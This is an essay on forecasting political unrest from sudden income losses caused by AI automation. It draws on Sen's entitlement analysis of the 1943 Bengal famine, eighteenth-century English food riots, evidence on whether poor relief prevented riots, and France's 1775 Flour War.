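# Forecasting political unrest from AI-driven income loss: the evidence of food riots and other income shocks

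## Income shocks, food riots and why people revolt

An income shock is a sudden fall in what a household can buy, either because prices rise or because earnings fall. Historians and economists have long studied when people hit by such shocks riot, strike, change their vote or put up with the loss, mostly by looking at bad harvests, slumps and wars. If AI systems take over a large share of paid work within a few years, many people could lose earnings faster than new jobs appear. No country has yet gone through such a loss, so forecasters turn to earlier cases of sudden hardship: food riots, machine-breaking, mass unemployment and unpaid wages.

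*Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (London, 2026) describes a steep fall in employers' demand for labour in under a decade, with new jobs lagging well behind the losses and people staying out of work or accepting lower pay even while total output grows. Charles London wrote the blog post in a day and does not call this outcome likely. He notes that the economist David Autor, who studied how Chinese imports affected American manufacturing towns, expects AI to disrupt work more slowly than those imports did, but London thinks recent progress points the other way. The pace of disruption affects a forecast of unrest because people have time to retire, retrain or move if the losses are spread over twenty years, but not if they happen within two.

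Unrest covers protests, riots, political strikes and attacks on property or officials. Voting for a radical party is a separate response, and people who would never join a protest or riot may still do it.

### Entitlement and the Bengal famine of 1943

Food riots over the price of bread can be related to job losses through the idea of entitlement, which the economist Amartya Sen set out in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). A person's entitlement is the goods they can lawfully command through wages, property, production or relief. Sen argued that people starve when their entitlement doesn't include enough food, which can happen even when there is enough food to go round. He uses the word descriptively, so a penniless man outside a bakery has no entitlement to the bread, even if he has a good moral claim to it.

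For a group that lives by selling one thing, Sen writes the most food it can obtain as

F = (q × p) / f

where q is the quantity the group sells, p is the price it gets and f is the price of food. A labourer sells days of work, so p is the daily wage. If food doubles in price while work and wages hold steady, F halves. If food prices stay put and the labourer finds only half the usual days of work, F halves again. Dear bread and lost wages are the same failure, entering the fraction at different places. Sen warns that so simple a formula would mislead in an industrial economy, where people also hold assets, but the logic carries over once savings and benefits go into the sum.

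Sen's main case is the Bengal famine of 1943. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths. Sen, using the inquiry's own method, estimated around three million, and Osmani, in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, gives two to three million. The inquiry blamed the famine on a serious shortage of rice after a cyclone, crop disease and the loss of imports from Japanese-occupied Burma. But Sen found that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Even with a generous allowance for population growth, the supply of rice and wheat per head was about 9% higher than in 1941.

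By 1943 the buying power of some groups in Bengal had collapsed. War spending, financed largely by printing money, raised incomes in the army, in construction and in the trades that served them. Official schemes guaranteed food to more than a million employees in Calcutta and to their dependants. Most farm labourers got neither the higher incomes nor the guaranteed food. Farmers and traders held back rice because they expected higher prices, and the wholesale price in Calcutta rose from 13 or 14 rupees per maund (about 82 pounds) in December 1942 to 37 in August 1943. Around Bolpur, in the district of Birbhum, an unskilled man's daily wage in May 1943 was 35% higher than in December 1941, but rice cost more than five times as much. A day's work therefore bought about a quarter of the rice it had bought before, and by that summer a barber's fee for a haircut bought less than a fifth.

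A survey of 386 villages found that 4.6% of farm-labouring families and 9.6% of fishing families fell into destitution between January 1943 and May 1944, against 1.3% of peasants and sharecroppers, who could eat what they grew. A true shortage would also have priced labourers out first, so the case against a shortage depends on the supply figures, which critics dispute. Mohiuddin Alamgir objected that annual totals hide a severe shortfall between April and October; Sen replied that a shortage for some and not for others is just what failing entitlements look like. Another critic, in *The Bengal Famine*, stresses that the Bengal government itself believed there was no real shortage, and so concentrated on releasing grain in Calcutta to frighten hoarders into selling. The dispute matters less for the comparison with lost wages, because on either view the victims were people whose earnings no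 longer bought rice.

Sen himself linked famine to unemployment. He argued that rich countries avoid famine because of social security rather than their average wealth. Many people in those countries are out of work for long periods, and without it they could get very little food.

### The two losses in figures

Suppose a household has a weekly budget of 100 and spends 60 of it on food. If food prices rise by half, the same food costs 90, and the extra 30 is 30% of the budget. If the household keeps eating as before, it has 10 left for rent, fuel and everything else, down from 40.

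Now suppose a second household has two earners who bring in 50 each. One loses their job, and benefits replace 45% of the lost wage (the replacement rate), or 22.5. Household income falls from 100 to 72.5, a loss of 27.5%. If this family also spends 60 on food, it has 12.5 left over. The percentages are illustrative, and a stricter measure reverses which family loses slightly more: the first can still afford 77% of its old basket of goods (100/130) and the second 72.5%. Either way, the two losses are about the same size.

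The price rise and the job losses are spread very differently across households. In a town of 1,000 such households, the price rise takes 30 from every one of them in the same week, and the people affected meet at the same market stalls. If one household in ten loses an earner, the town loses 2,750 a week instead of 30,000. Those losses may arrive over months, and the other 900 households carry on as before. A given percentage fall in income may therefore draw a crowd if it comes from a price rise, but leave a hundred households to cope privately if it comes from job losses. A forecaster who models only the percentage will miss this difference.

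### Rival accounts of revolt

The simplest explanation of revolt is that people rebel when they can no longer survive, but reports from the Bengal famine of 1943 don't support the idea that the hungriest rebel most. If hardship were the explanation, unrest over AI would rise with the income loss that remained after relief, and decent benefits would prevent most of it. Sen quotes officials who reported hunger marches in December 1942 and frequent looting of rice in March 1943. By the summer, when starvation was near its worst, they described bands of people searching for rice, thousands of starving beggars and bodies in the streets. People died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was protecting. These reports are only a selection, so they cannot show how much looting went on later.

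The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr argued in *Why Men Rebel* (1970) that the motive for revolt is relative deprivation, which *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr 2011) restates as the gap people perceive between what they believe is rightfully theirs and what they think they can get and keep. This is entitlement in the moral sense, which Sen set aside. On this account, an analyst who drops from a high salary to a modest wage might be angrier about AI than a cleaner who was poor all along. For anger to lead to revolt, Gurr argued, people must also think that action is justified and useful, and their capacity to act must hold up against the government's capacity to repress them or channel their anger.

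Relative deprivation has a poor record as a forecasting tool. In *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*, Walker and Smith write that it is seductive as an explanation after the event, but that many direct tests were less successful and it had fallen into disrepute by the 1980s. Forecasters who want to apply it to AI have to measure expectations before the jobs go, because almost any riot can be attributed to disappointed expectations in hindsight.

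James Davies argued that people revolt as soon as a long period of improvement ends in a sharp drop, a pattern known as the J-curve. If he was right, professions whose pay had risen for decades would be the most likely to revolt when AI cut their incomes, and they would do so quickly.

In *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973), Albert Hirschman considers why people often wait before they revolt. He imagines a driver stuck in a two-lane tunnel with both lanes heading the same way. When the other lane starts to move, the driver cheers up, taking it as a sign that the jam has broken. If only the other lane keeps moving, the driver begins to suspect foul play and may cross into that lane. Hirschman compares tolerance of other people's gains to "a credit that falls due at a certain date". He cites a 1961 survey in the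 poor settlements of Rio de Janeiro, where nearly half of respondents said their own situation had worsened over five years and another three in ten saw little change. Most still agreed that industrial growth had benefited people like themselves.

Hirschman also describes the reverse effect, which is more relevant to AI. When a neighbour loses a job, people who kept theirs take it as a sign of their own future and grow worried. If AI's early gains led everyone to expect to benefit, people could be patient for a while. But if the first news is of layoffs, that patience may never develop, and fear could spread to many of the 900 households in the example above that had lost nothing.

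In his account of the moral economy behind English food riots, the historian E. P. Thompson emphasised the breach of a duty over the size of the loss. A crowd that shares beliefs about fair prices and mutual obligations takes their violation as licence to act. Tilly (1978), in *From Mobilization to Revolution*, gives an example that was not about food prices. In August 1765, crowds in Suffolk spent a week tearing down one workhouse after another. The parishes had long paid the poor a miserable sum at home, which the poor regarded as a right, and were now moving to confine them in workhouses and make them work. The crowds demanded "that the poor should be maintained as usual". On this account, a fast AI shock would provoke people where it broke an understanding they thought binding, such as that a profitable firm keeps its staff. People who had never counted on the job would be quieter.

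Charles Tilly argues that groups act when they are organised, meaning that their members recognise a common identity, have dense ties to one another and can put money, time or labour under collective control. He rejects the J-curve because he thinks only groups that have already mobilised respond quickly to a decline, and that they respond to another party's threat to their established rights, seldom to deprivation in general. He accepts that the poor and weak also mobilise defensively when someone threatens the little they have, and he counts food riots among the examples. For AI, this implies early action by unions and professional bodies whose members still have jobs, and rather little from scattered people who have already lost theirs. Tilly also notes that strikes become more frequent in prosperous times, when workers have resources to spare and employers have more to lose. This casts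 doubt on the strike as a last resort, as does the fact that people whose work is now done by machines have no labour to withhold.

Gurr later conceded much of this, writing that most research confirms that how people are organised is the immediate source of political action. But he complained that Tilly never carefully explained how grievances shape that organising. Both points seem right, but they leave open whether unorganised people who lose their income fast will act at all. Past cases can help answer that.

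### What to compare across cases

Five features of each case bear on these accounts.

Speed is the time between the start of the loss and when households have to cut back. Around Bolpur, the amount of rice a day's wage could buy fell by about two-thirds between February and May 1943. Farm wages, which peaked at the winter harvest, had not been set to allow for this fall.

A visible beneficiary is a person, firm or site that people can identify as gaining from their loss. Food rioters usually had one within walking distance. Workers made redundant by AI have more candidates to blame (the employer, the AI developer, the customers who pay less) and may not focus their anger on any of them.

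Perceived legitimacy is how far the people who lose from a change accept it, and those who decide on it, as fair and rightful. It should be assessed separately from whether people can see who gains, because they may see this and still think the gain is deserved. It is also the easiest feature to judge in hindsight, by assuming that people who rioted must have thought the change illegitimate. Petitions, court cases or surveys from before the unrest are much better evidence.

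Concentration, the extent to which people who lose income live or work together and know one another, may affect the size of protests more than their number. Clark Kerr and Abraham Siegel argued that isolated communities of similar workers, such as miners, would strike most. Tilly checked this against French records and found that miners struck rarely, though their strikes were big and long, and that the ranking of industries did not fit the theory.

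The effect of relief depends first on the share of lost income it replaces, but also on its timing and terms, as the Suffolk workhouses show. Relief may also improve some outcomes and not others. London cites East Germany after 1990, where the employed share of working-age people fell from 83% to 65% in nine years while huge transfers from the West supported incomes. Death rates fell, but people who had lost jobs were less trusting and identified less with mainstream parties up to thirty years later.

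### Telling cause from correlation

These features tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused the unrest. Even the simplest relation, between food prices and riots, can run in both directions. High prices may cause riots, but riots also raise prices by closing roads and setting off panic buying. A failing government can also cause both high prices and riots.

Economists often deal with this by using an instrumental variable, an outside factor that shifts the suspected cause but should affect the outcome only through that cause. Suppose a drought in a distant exporting country raises the price of bread in a city that buys its grain. Neither the city's rioters nor its government caused the drought. If such droughts raise the city's bread price by 10% on average, and the city has two more riots in those years than in others, the researcher attributes the two extra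 riots to the 10% rise. The calculation excludes other price movements, which unrest itself may have caused.

The method works only if drought affects riots through food prices and in no other way. If the same drought also cuts the wages that migrants send home to the city, lost earnings cause some of the riots and the estimated effect of prices is too high. No statistical test can fully rule this out, so the researcher has to argue against it from knowledge of the place. Applying the result to AI is also difficult, because an estimate based on droughts describes how people respond to a loss that they may well put down to bad luck, whereas workers who lose their pay to AI will know that somebody chose to deploy it.

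## English food riots, 1740 to 1801

Scarcity and high prices set off waves of food riots across much of England in 1740, 1756–57, 1766, 1795 and 1800–01. Bohstedt's *The Politics of Provisions* (2010) covers some 800 riots over three centuries. When prices were high, a labourer's family might spend more than half its weekly budget on bread. Farmers, grain dealers and millers, many of whom lived or traded nearby, gained when prices rose further.

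### The Gloucestershire rising of 1766

A well-described riot took place in the cloth-making district of Gloucestershire in September 1766, a year when food was scarce. The county sheriff, himself a clothier, reported on it in letters that E. P. Thompson used in *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century* (1971).

On a Friday, a crowd of weavers, mechanics, labourers, apprentices and boys gathered at the sound of horns. They went first to a mill near the town, where they cut open bags of flour, gave some away, carried some off and destroyed grain. Then they went to the main markets and set the price of grain themselves. They visited farmers, millers, bakers and small shopkeepers, and sold their grain, flour, bread, cheese, butter and bacon at prices the crowd chose. They generally handed the takings to the owner, or left the money if the owner was out. The sheriff wrote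 that they stole very little, and that they no longer let women and boys come along, to prevent theft.

After visiting the mills and markets around Gloucester, Stroud and Cirencester, the rioters split into parties of fifty and a hundred and went out to the villages. At one farmhouse they politely asked the household to thresh its wheat and sell it at market for five shillings a bushel. The household agreed and gave them food they had not asked for, and the rioters left. Elsewhere they broke into granaries. At a house where somebody shot at them, they forced their way in, wrecked the furniture and windows and pulled tiles off the roof. They later said they were sorry, because the owner had been away and had not fired the shots.

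A large party also called on the sheriff. They put down their cudgels and listened patiently while he lectured them, then cheered the king, picked up the cudgels and went back to setting prices. Rioters went into the cloth workshops and forced the men to join them, "willing or unwilling", so the size of the crowd is a poor measure of how many people agreed with it.

Magistrates elsewhere were less patient. *Rural Workers and the Role of the Rural in Eighteenth-Century English Food Rioting* (Griffin, 2021) describes a riot at New Alresford, a small market town in Hampshire. The authorities in Winchester heard of the plan the evening before and sent cavalry and militia. The militia saw no sign of trouble and left in the afternoon. That evening people came in from the surrounding parishes with staves and sticks, and hooted at the farmers and millers. Three magistrates reasoned with them, read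 the Riot Act (a formal order to disperse) and had the cavalry parade through the streets, all without effect. They then ordered a charge with the flat of the sword, which emptied the town. The authorities took nine prisoners the next day. Four of them, all labourers, stood trial, and three were convicted. This crowd had seized nothing and set no price, so not all food riots took the form of the orderly forced sales in Gloucestershire.

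### The rules that dealers broke

Thompson was arguing against historians who treated riots as an automatic response to hunger. One of them, W. W. Rostow, had combined unemployment and food prices in a "social tension chart" to track unrest. Thompson accepted that hungry people protest, but he thought historians who stopped at such a chart could not explain what those people chose to do. In almost every riot he found a crowd that believed it was defending traditional rights, usually with the wider community's support. Offences against this moral economy set off riots "quite as much as actual deprivation".

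The beliefs came largely from older market law. Farmers were supposed to bring their grain to the local market in bulk, and could not sell it standing in the field or hold it back for a better price. A bell opened the market, and the poor bought first, in small amounts. Larger dealers could buy only after a second bell, and could not resell in the same market at a profit within three months. Millers took a customary toll, and a regulation called the Assize of Bread tied the price or weight of a loaf to the price of wheat. In bad years between 1580 and 1630, the government also told magistrates, in its Book of Orders, to inspect barns, send grain to market and press for a reasonable price. The Gloucestershire crowd did much the same more than a century later.

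By then sellers were breaking most of these rules. Many farmers carried only a sample of grain to town and sold the rest privately, leaving little on open sale. At Oxford in June 1757, a crowd seized and divided a load because they suspected that the owner had already sold it by sample and brought it to market for show. Dealers bought so much that farmers lost interest in selling a bushel to a poor family. People suspected millers of adulterating flour, and some millers stopped serving their neighbours. At Chudleigh in Devon, in 1795, a crowd destroyed the machinery of a miller whose contract to supply the navy had left the town without flour.

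Exports caused some of the worst anger. For much of the century the government paid a bounty on grain sent abroad, so English taxpayers were helping foreigners buy it, sometimes for less than the English price. In 1773, seven or eight hundred Cornish tin miners went to the port of Padstow and offered the exporters 17 shillings for 24 gallons of wheat. The exporters refused, and the miners broke open the cellars and took everything without paying.

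A change in the measure could also provoke people. In Hampshire, sellers replaced a nine-gallon bushel with an eight-gallon one while prices were rising. Buyers then paid as much for eight gallons as they used to pay for nine, an increase of 12.5% per gallon.

The law gave the crowds some encouragement. Parliament repealed the statutes against middlemen in 1772, but in 1795 the Lord Chief Justice announced that some of their practices were still crimes at common law. In years of scarcity, magistrates put up notices threatening dealers and prosecuted a few small traders. People had also petitioned against breaches of the rules. Poor inhabitants of Stony Stratford did so in 1710 over sales at the barn door, and several boroughs petitioned Parliament in 1733 against buying by sample. These petitions show that the rioters' grievance was not just an excuse made up afterwards.

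Adam Smith and other economists thought that such crowds harmed themselves. They argued that a high price in a bad year makes people eat less, so the grain lasts until the next harvest. If a crowd forces the price down, stocks may run out in the last few months. Thompson replied that nobody had shown that the trade worked this way, and that poor families cut other things before they cut bread. A writer in 1758 described people who spent half of each shilling on bread in a normal year and all of it when prices were high. Sellers could profit greatly from scarcity. The agricultural writer Arthur Young calculated in 1796 that the wheat crop was less than 25% short while the price had risen 81%, which gave farming £20 million more than in a normal year.

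### How much hunger explains

Some of what the crowds did is hard to explain by hunger alone. They often scattered grain along the road or threw it in the river, and they wrecked mills they would soon need. When they took food, they often paid for it. In 1766, lacemakers from Honiton seized corn from farmers, sold it in the market, and brought the farmers the money and the empty sacks.

Crowds were also selective about their targets. Many went to the nearest baker, but others passed the bakers by and went to the mills. Thompson thinks the Assize of Bread protected bakers because it publicly limited their profit. The season also mattered. Riots in September and October often followed a harvest that had looked plentiful but had not brought the price down, so people could reasonably suspect that somebody was holding grain back.

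In December 1800 a new law banned millers from making anything except wholemeal flour. Women in Sussex marched to a windmill and cut up the cloth the miller used for sifting flour. Other people complained that the brown bread upset their stomachs and left them too weak to work, so the protest was about nourishment as well as custom.

This is good evidence about how rioters behaved, but weaker evidence about where and when they would riot. Thompson collected cases of riots, without a matching set of towns where dealers broke the same rules and nobody rioted. Farmers sold by sample for decades, in good years and bad, but the large waves of rioting came when food was expensive. High prices seem to explain which years had the most unrest, and the broken rules help explain whom the crowd targeted and what it demanded.

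### Riots as bargaining

Bohstedt gives more weight to need. Rioters repeatedly said they would rather be hanged than starved, and he thinks this motivated them more than any attachment to old market rules. He credits country gentlemen, more than the crowds, with fostering the idea of a paternal duty to the poor. In his account, a riot was a form of negotiation familiar to both sides. The crowd showed that it could do damage, and the magistrates responded with some mixture of force, relief and pressure on sellers. By demanding food as their due, rioters also avoided the humiliation of asking for charity.

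This sort of bargaining depends on local networks. In an earlier comparison of Devon and Manchester, Bohstedt argued that it worked best in stable, medium-sized towns, where rioters knew one another and the magistrates knew them. In fast-growing Manchester these ties were weaker, and riots were harder to settle. Bohstedt also holds that the rioters of 1740 invented new traditions, according to Times Higher Education's *Mob rule with an eye for morals* (2000), a review of later essays on Thompson's idea. If so, their resemblance to Tudor magistrates is less significant than Thompson thought.

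Other critics question whether the moral code was shared. John Stevenson, whose view Griffin summarises, wrote that food rioters were a minority drawn from the towns and did not represent the common people. The forced recruitment in Gloucestershire gives this some support, as does a case from Kettering, where a baker raised a mob against a woman who had complained to the justices about short-weight bread.

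Many of the details fit both Thompson's account and Bohstedt's. At Portsea in 1795, the crowd paid the bakers and butchers who accepted its price exactly what it had offered, and ransacked the shops of those who refused. This could have been justice or a practical way to make the next shopkeeper agree. In Newcastle in 1740, leaders of the coal miners and the grain merchants had agreed on prices, with an alderman as arbitrator. After the agreement broke down, officials fired into a crowd from the steps of the Guildhall. Miners and boatmen then stormed the building, destroyed the town's books and shared out its money. The riot fits Thompson's account because a promise was broken, and Bohstedt's because a negotiation failed.

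The accounts lead to different forecasts. If Thompson is right, people can riot over a loss that results from a breach of an accepted duty, even when they have little hope of a concession. If Bohstedt is right, they also need neighbours they can rely on and somebody within reach who can give them what they want. A worker who loses a job to software from a distant company may have neither.

### Why the worst-off often stayed quiet

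Until recently, historians thought that farm labourers hardly ever took part in food riots, although they were poor and lived among the fields. Bohstedt argued that this was because they depended on farmers and the parish. They could get parish relief, buy grain cheaply from the farmers they worked for, or steal a little, which the farmers tolerated. If they rioted, they risked losing both their work and their relief. Andrew Charlesworth and Adrian Randall added that a farmer would recognise his own labourer in a crowd, whereas miners and weavers often arrived as strangers. Miners and weavers were also more independent, because they had several possible employers or worked under little direct control.

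Griffin found many riots that do not fit this picture. At Yarm in Yorkshire, two farm labourers' wives stopped a wagon before dawn and gathered a crowd that carried away 22 bushels of wheat. In Dorset, labouring people stopped a baker's cart at Holnest, bought the bread at full price and went home. Around Petworth in Sussex, a crowd emptied a dealer's store and then searched a mill at Hardham, where they found no more grain than the miller's family needed and left it alone. Country people also travelled to towns to protest, as they did at New Alresford.

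Griffin thinks historians missed such riots partly because of how they counted. Bohstedt's sample left out gatherings below a minimum size, and newspapers and courts often ignored small rural ones. The reported occupations may also be wrong, because miners had a reputation for disorder and witnesses tended to blame them. Most labourers bought their bread, and there is little evidence that farmers generally sold them cheap grain.

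These cases show that farm labourers could riot and sometimes led riots. They do not show how often labourers, by far the largest group of workers, rioted relative to their numbers. Dependence may still have kept many of them from rioting. The aid also caused resentment between poor people. In Chichester, militiamen who had joined townspeople and villagers in a protest over prices complained that the villagers could get bread because they had parish relief and charity, while the soldiers could not.

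### Did poor relief prevent riots?

Parish relief varied from county to county and, unlike a moral code, can be measured. Under the Old Poor Law (1601 to 1834), every parish had to tax property to support its poor. *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) estimates that in 1685 to 1688 relief equaled about 10% of the income of the poorer half of households, and 31% of the income of the poorest quarter. In the 1780s England spent 7.5 times as much per head on relief as France. These figures are averages that include families who received nothing, so they do not show what share of a recipient's lost income was replaced.

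Greif and Iyigun also sorted 101 major disturbances between 1770 and 1806 by cause. Food accounted for 21, labour disputes for 13 and new technology for 13. They attributed 54 of the 101 to economic causes. An earlier version of their work, *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (2012), gave 51, so some of the sorting depends on judgement.

Their main test covered 39 counties. They took a figure for relief per head in 1685, 1750, 1776, 1784, 1803 and 1815, and counted the food riots in each county in the years that followed. The average was 0.78 riots a year. For 1685 and 1750 the figure is actual spending on the poor, but for the other dates it is all the local tax raised, only part of which went on relief.

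In one of the main comparisons, a county whose relief was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) had 0.41 fewer riots a year, a difference of about half the average number. This falls to 0.19 and is no longer statistically significant after allowing for spending on law enforcement and distance from London. Both estimates also compare different dates, when relief and rioting were changing for other reasons. Allowing for differences between periods leaves a reduction of 0.04 riots a year, which is indistinguishable from zero.

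Greif and Iyigun explain this by a change in the early nineteenth century. They argue that the authorities stopped using relief to keep order, and that relief began to increase the population, which brought new poverty. When they leave out the years after 1815, and compare each county with itself over time as well as with other counties, the result depends on the type of model:

| Outcome, leaving out the years after 1815 | Model | Change with one standard deviation more relief |
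|---|---|---|
| Riots a year | Linear | 0.05 fewer, not significant |
| Riots a year | Poisson, designed for counts | About 57% fewer |
| Whether a county had any riot in the period | Linear | 37 percentage points less likely |
| Riots a year, where there was at least one | Linear | No clear effect |

The third row is the best evidence that relief mattered, because the effect remains under the stricter comparison in a simple model. It suggests that relief helped stop riots from starting but had little effect on the number of riots in counties that had any. The fading of the effect after 1815 is harder to interpret, because English crowds had largely given up food riots by then, leaving few for relief to prevent.

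Magistrates might also have given more relief where they expected unrest, which would make relief look less effective than it was. Greif and Iyigun therefore used two instrumental variables: the share of its population a county lost around the time of the Black Death, and the amount of usable land it had. The riots could not have affected either.

They are still poor instruments. They need to predict relief well, but the usual measure of this (the F statistic) is 8.1 in one version and 6.9 in the other, and researchers commonly look for at least 10. Usable land may also have affected riots directly, since a county with more farmland probably had more grain wagons for a crowd to stop. In separate calculations that hold relief constant, both instruments still predict riots, which is a warning sign, although it could have other causes. The two instruments pass a statistical test of whether their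 estimates are consistent with each other, but consistent estimates could both be wrong.

The instrumental estimates are also doubtful because they are so large. For 1750, they imply that one standard deviation more relief prevented about four riots per county per year, when the average county had fewer than one. They therefore add little to the simpler comparisons, which show fewer riots where relief was higher, by anything from almost nothing to somewhat more than half. A forecaster who assumed that generous benefits would halve unrest over AI would be relying on the more favourable end of that range.

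Greif and Iyigun also looked at protests over land and enclosure, the fencing off of common land. More relief did not reduce these protests, and in some models it was associated with more of them. They take this as evidence that relief calmed only unrest with economic motives. But enclosure took away people's livelihoods, and elsewhere in the paper they count it among the economic causes of disorder. Relief may have failed to reduce these protests because it did not make up for the permanent loss of land.

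It is also unclear how relief kept the peace. It may have fed people who would otherwise have been desperate, or it may equally have made them afraid to offend the local ratepayers and officials who decided whether they got it. County totals cannot distinguish these explanations, and only the first is a reason to expect people to accept their loss.

### What the rioters won

Many riots won concessions at once. At Lamberhurst in Kent, about forty people told a firm of millers to lower the price of flour by the following Monday, or thousands would come and pull down the mill. The army sent militia to guard it. A larger party came back five days later anyway, and the local gentlemen who had gathered to meet them agreed to the demand. In 1795 some soldiers took the crowd's side. At Wells, men of the 122nd Regiment seized butter that dealers had bought for more than 10 pence a pound, then sold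 it themselves for 8 pence.

A price forced on sellers lasted only as long as they expected the crowd to return, but some gains were permanent. The Manchester riot of 1757, in which at least four people died, ended a monopoly that had forced townspeople to use particular mills. Parliament repealed the wholemeal flour law of 1800 in less than two months. Towns also learned to act before a riot by setting up emergency funds and publicly supported mills and bakeries in bad years.

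Punishments for rioters varied a great deal. Two of those arrested at Yarm, the women who had stopped the wagon, went to prison for six months. After a four-hour disturbance at Edenbridge in Kent, the court fined six labourers, who had 23 children between them, a shilling each. That crowd had asked for higher wages as well as cheaper flour.

Towards the end of the century, rural protesters made such demands more often. One February, people from several Sussex villages went together to the magistrates at Lewes. Those from Buxted wanted lower food prices, those from Framfield threatened to strike unless they could live better, and those from Chiddingly and East Hoathly asked for more poor relief.

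## France, 1775 to 1789: bread riots after grain deregulation

French law, like English law, had long required farmers to sell their grain openly and let the poor buy first. The French crown also took responsibility for keeping towns supplied, and its officials intervened when bread became scarce. In September 1774, during a poor harvest, the crown gave up much of this role. The following spring, crowds rioted across the Paris region in what became known as the Flour War. Troops ended the riots within weeks, but in 1789 another shortage helped bring down the old regime.

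### The old rules and Turgot's reform

The historian Louise Tilly describes the grain rules Turgot inherited. Many resembled the old English ones, such as the ban on buying wheat standing in the field and the link between the price of bread and the price of wheat. Once a seller had named a price, the grain had to stay in the market until it sold, and after three market days the authorities could force a lower price. Large farmers, nobles and royal officials could not deal in grain, and other merchants had to register.

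In bad years officials inspected farms and granaries and ordered grain to market, and the crown sometimes bought grain abroad and sold it at a loss. The crown was much more reluctant to fix the price of grain. During the famine of 1709 the king's council discussed setting a national price but decided against it, because experienced officials expected farmers to find many ways to evade it. Ordinary people still thought that magistrates had a duty to set a fair price.

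The physiocrats, a group of economists, wanted to abolish these controls. In 1763 and 1764 the crown opened the grain trade to anyone and allowed exports, but it reversed course in 1770 after bad harvests, riots and objections from the parlements (the regional high courts). Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, who became finance minister in 1774, tried again. His edict of 13 September freed the trade within the kingdom. World History Encyclopedia's *Flour War* describes the edict as poorly timed. Turgot thought the old rules mainly gave magistrates an excuse to pose as protectors of the people, and he wanted the public to see the details and realise how absurd the rules were.

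The reform changed how people could interpret a shortage. Under the old rules, a dealer who bought grain at the farm and carted it away in a bad year was breaking the law, and magistrates had a duty to stop him. The edict made this trade legal and required magistrates to leave the dealer alone. Officials had faced the same restriction in the 1760s. *The Famine Plot Persuasion in Eighteenth-Century France* (Kaplan, 1982) quotes the intendant of Orléans, the crown's chief official in the province, who was sure in 1768 that a privileged company had caused the local shortage. He complained that he could not even question its buyers without seeming to interfere with free trade.

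It is hard to say how much the edict raised prices because the harvest was poor in the same season, and people buying bread at the time could not separate the two causes either. Macmillan's *Food Riots and Peasant Uprisings* attributes the increases in several provincial cities to deregulation, while Bouton (1993), in *The Flour War*, also cites the poor harvest.

### The Flour War

The riots began in late April 1775 in the market town of Beaumont-sur-Oise and spread through the Paris Basin for about three weeks. World History Encyclopedia puts the total at about 300. Most rioters set prices, much as the Gloucestershire crowds of 1766 had done. They also stopped grain from leaving their villages and attacked convoys on the way to Paris. Women often led the riots.

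The authorities disagreed about how to respond. At Versailles the governor, the prince of Poix, gave in to a crowd and lowered the price of bread, which people at court thought foolish. In Paris the posted price went up by half a sol the day after trouble started, and bakers had orders not to sell for less. According to EBSCO's *Flour War*, crowds raided more than a thousand Paris bakeries in one day. The head of the Paris police opposed Turgot's policy and had to resign, and the Paris parlement asked the king to lower bread to a price people could afford. The government told parish priests to preach that taking food and paying less than its value was theft. A Parisian bookseller who heard one of these sermons wrote in his diary that the congregation grumbled.

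On 4 May the government ordered two armies, 25,000 men in all, into the market towns and the countryside, and stationed a third army in Paris. The riots were over by the middle of the month. The crowds do not seem to have killed anyone. The authorities arrested 548 people but condemned only two to death, and EBSCO links this leniency partly to the prospect of a very good harvest and much cheaper bread. The troops were probably the main reason the riots ended, because the new grain was still in the fields. The expected fall in prices may help explain why the riots did not start again.

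### The belief in a famine plot

In each major shortage of the eighteenth century, many French people believed the shortage was deliberate. They suspected ministers, bankers, tax collectors and royal mistresses of working with merchants, millers and bakers to starve the public for profit. Judges, senior officials and princes believed this, as did labourers. In 1725 a police agent heard customers in a Paris café say that the king's advisers had gone into the grain trade because it was the surest way to make money, since nobody could do without bread. According to a poster from 1768, when bread in Paris cost twice the normal price, shortages under earlier kings had come from war or bad weather, but now "the king is a grain merchant".

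Kaplan argues that the belief in a plot had some basis in fact. Merchants exported grain while people at home went short, some markets sold rotten grain in the king's name, and local officials often traded illegally. He leaves open whether any large plot existed, because he wants to explain why people found the idea so believable. One reason is that the government bought and stored grain in secret, through financiers whom the public already distrusted. People took the government's inaction in a shortage as proof that it was involved, but they also suspected its motives when it bought grain to help them.

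In 1773, local people in Bordeaux accused a banker named Bethmann of belonging to a company that had caused a grain shortage. He had helped the government buy grain, apparently out of goodwill. He hired twenty armed guards and begged the finance minister, Joseph Marie Terray, to explain the purchases in public. Terray refused, partly because he thought nobody would believe him.

Turgot, Terray's successor, made the suspicions more credible. He closed the agency that had bought grain for the crown, seized its papers and had an assistant investigate the two men who ran it. When the riots broke out in 1775, he blamed them on a plot too. He said it was organised by grain agents who had lost their business when he took office, and he arrested the same two men. Kaplan thinks blaming a plot made it easier for Turgot to use force, because he could tell himself that the rioters were not really hungry.

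French people blamed a distant company that few could have described, as well as nearby bakers and merchants. Workers who lose their pay to software made far away might therefore still find someone to blame. But blame does not always lead to a riot. In the autumn of 1725, a woman from Lyon living in Paris complained that Parisians did nothing but talk and ought to have revolted two months earlier. There had been one riot, against the bakers of an eastern suburb. Kaplan's police reports and diaries show how widely people held the belief, but he does not compare places where it was strong with places where it was weak, so they cannot show how many riots it caused.

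### Why riots followed the grain

Louise Tilly points out that French food riots went on until the 1850s, although shortages killed far fewer people after 1710, which suggests that hunger was not their main cause. The riots always came in years of high prices, but usually not where prices were highest. They broke out in productive districts that were supplying grain to Paris, the army or foreign buyers, especially along the rivers. In 1709 people in Burgundy stopped grain on its way to Lyon and said there was no justice in dying of hunger to feed that city. In 1816 crowds around Toulouse stopped barges taking grain to Provence, where it was needed, even though the local harvest was good.

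She attributes this to the growth of markets and the state. Heavier taxes forced peasants to sell more of their crop, and many of them then had to buy food. The capital and the army needed more grain from further away. At the same time, the government was giving up the controls that had protected consumers, so crowds took over, searching granaries, blocking shipments and setting prices. Like Thompson in his work on England, she thinks a moral economy made them feel entitled to do so.

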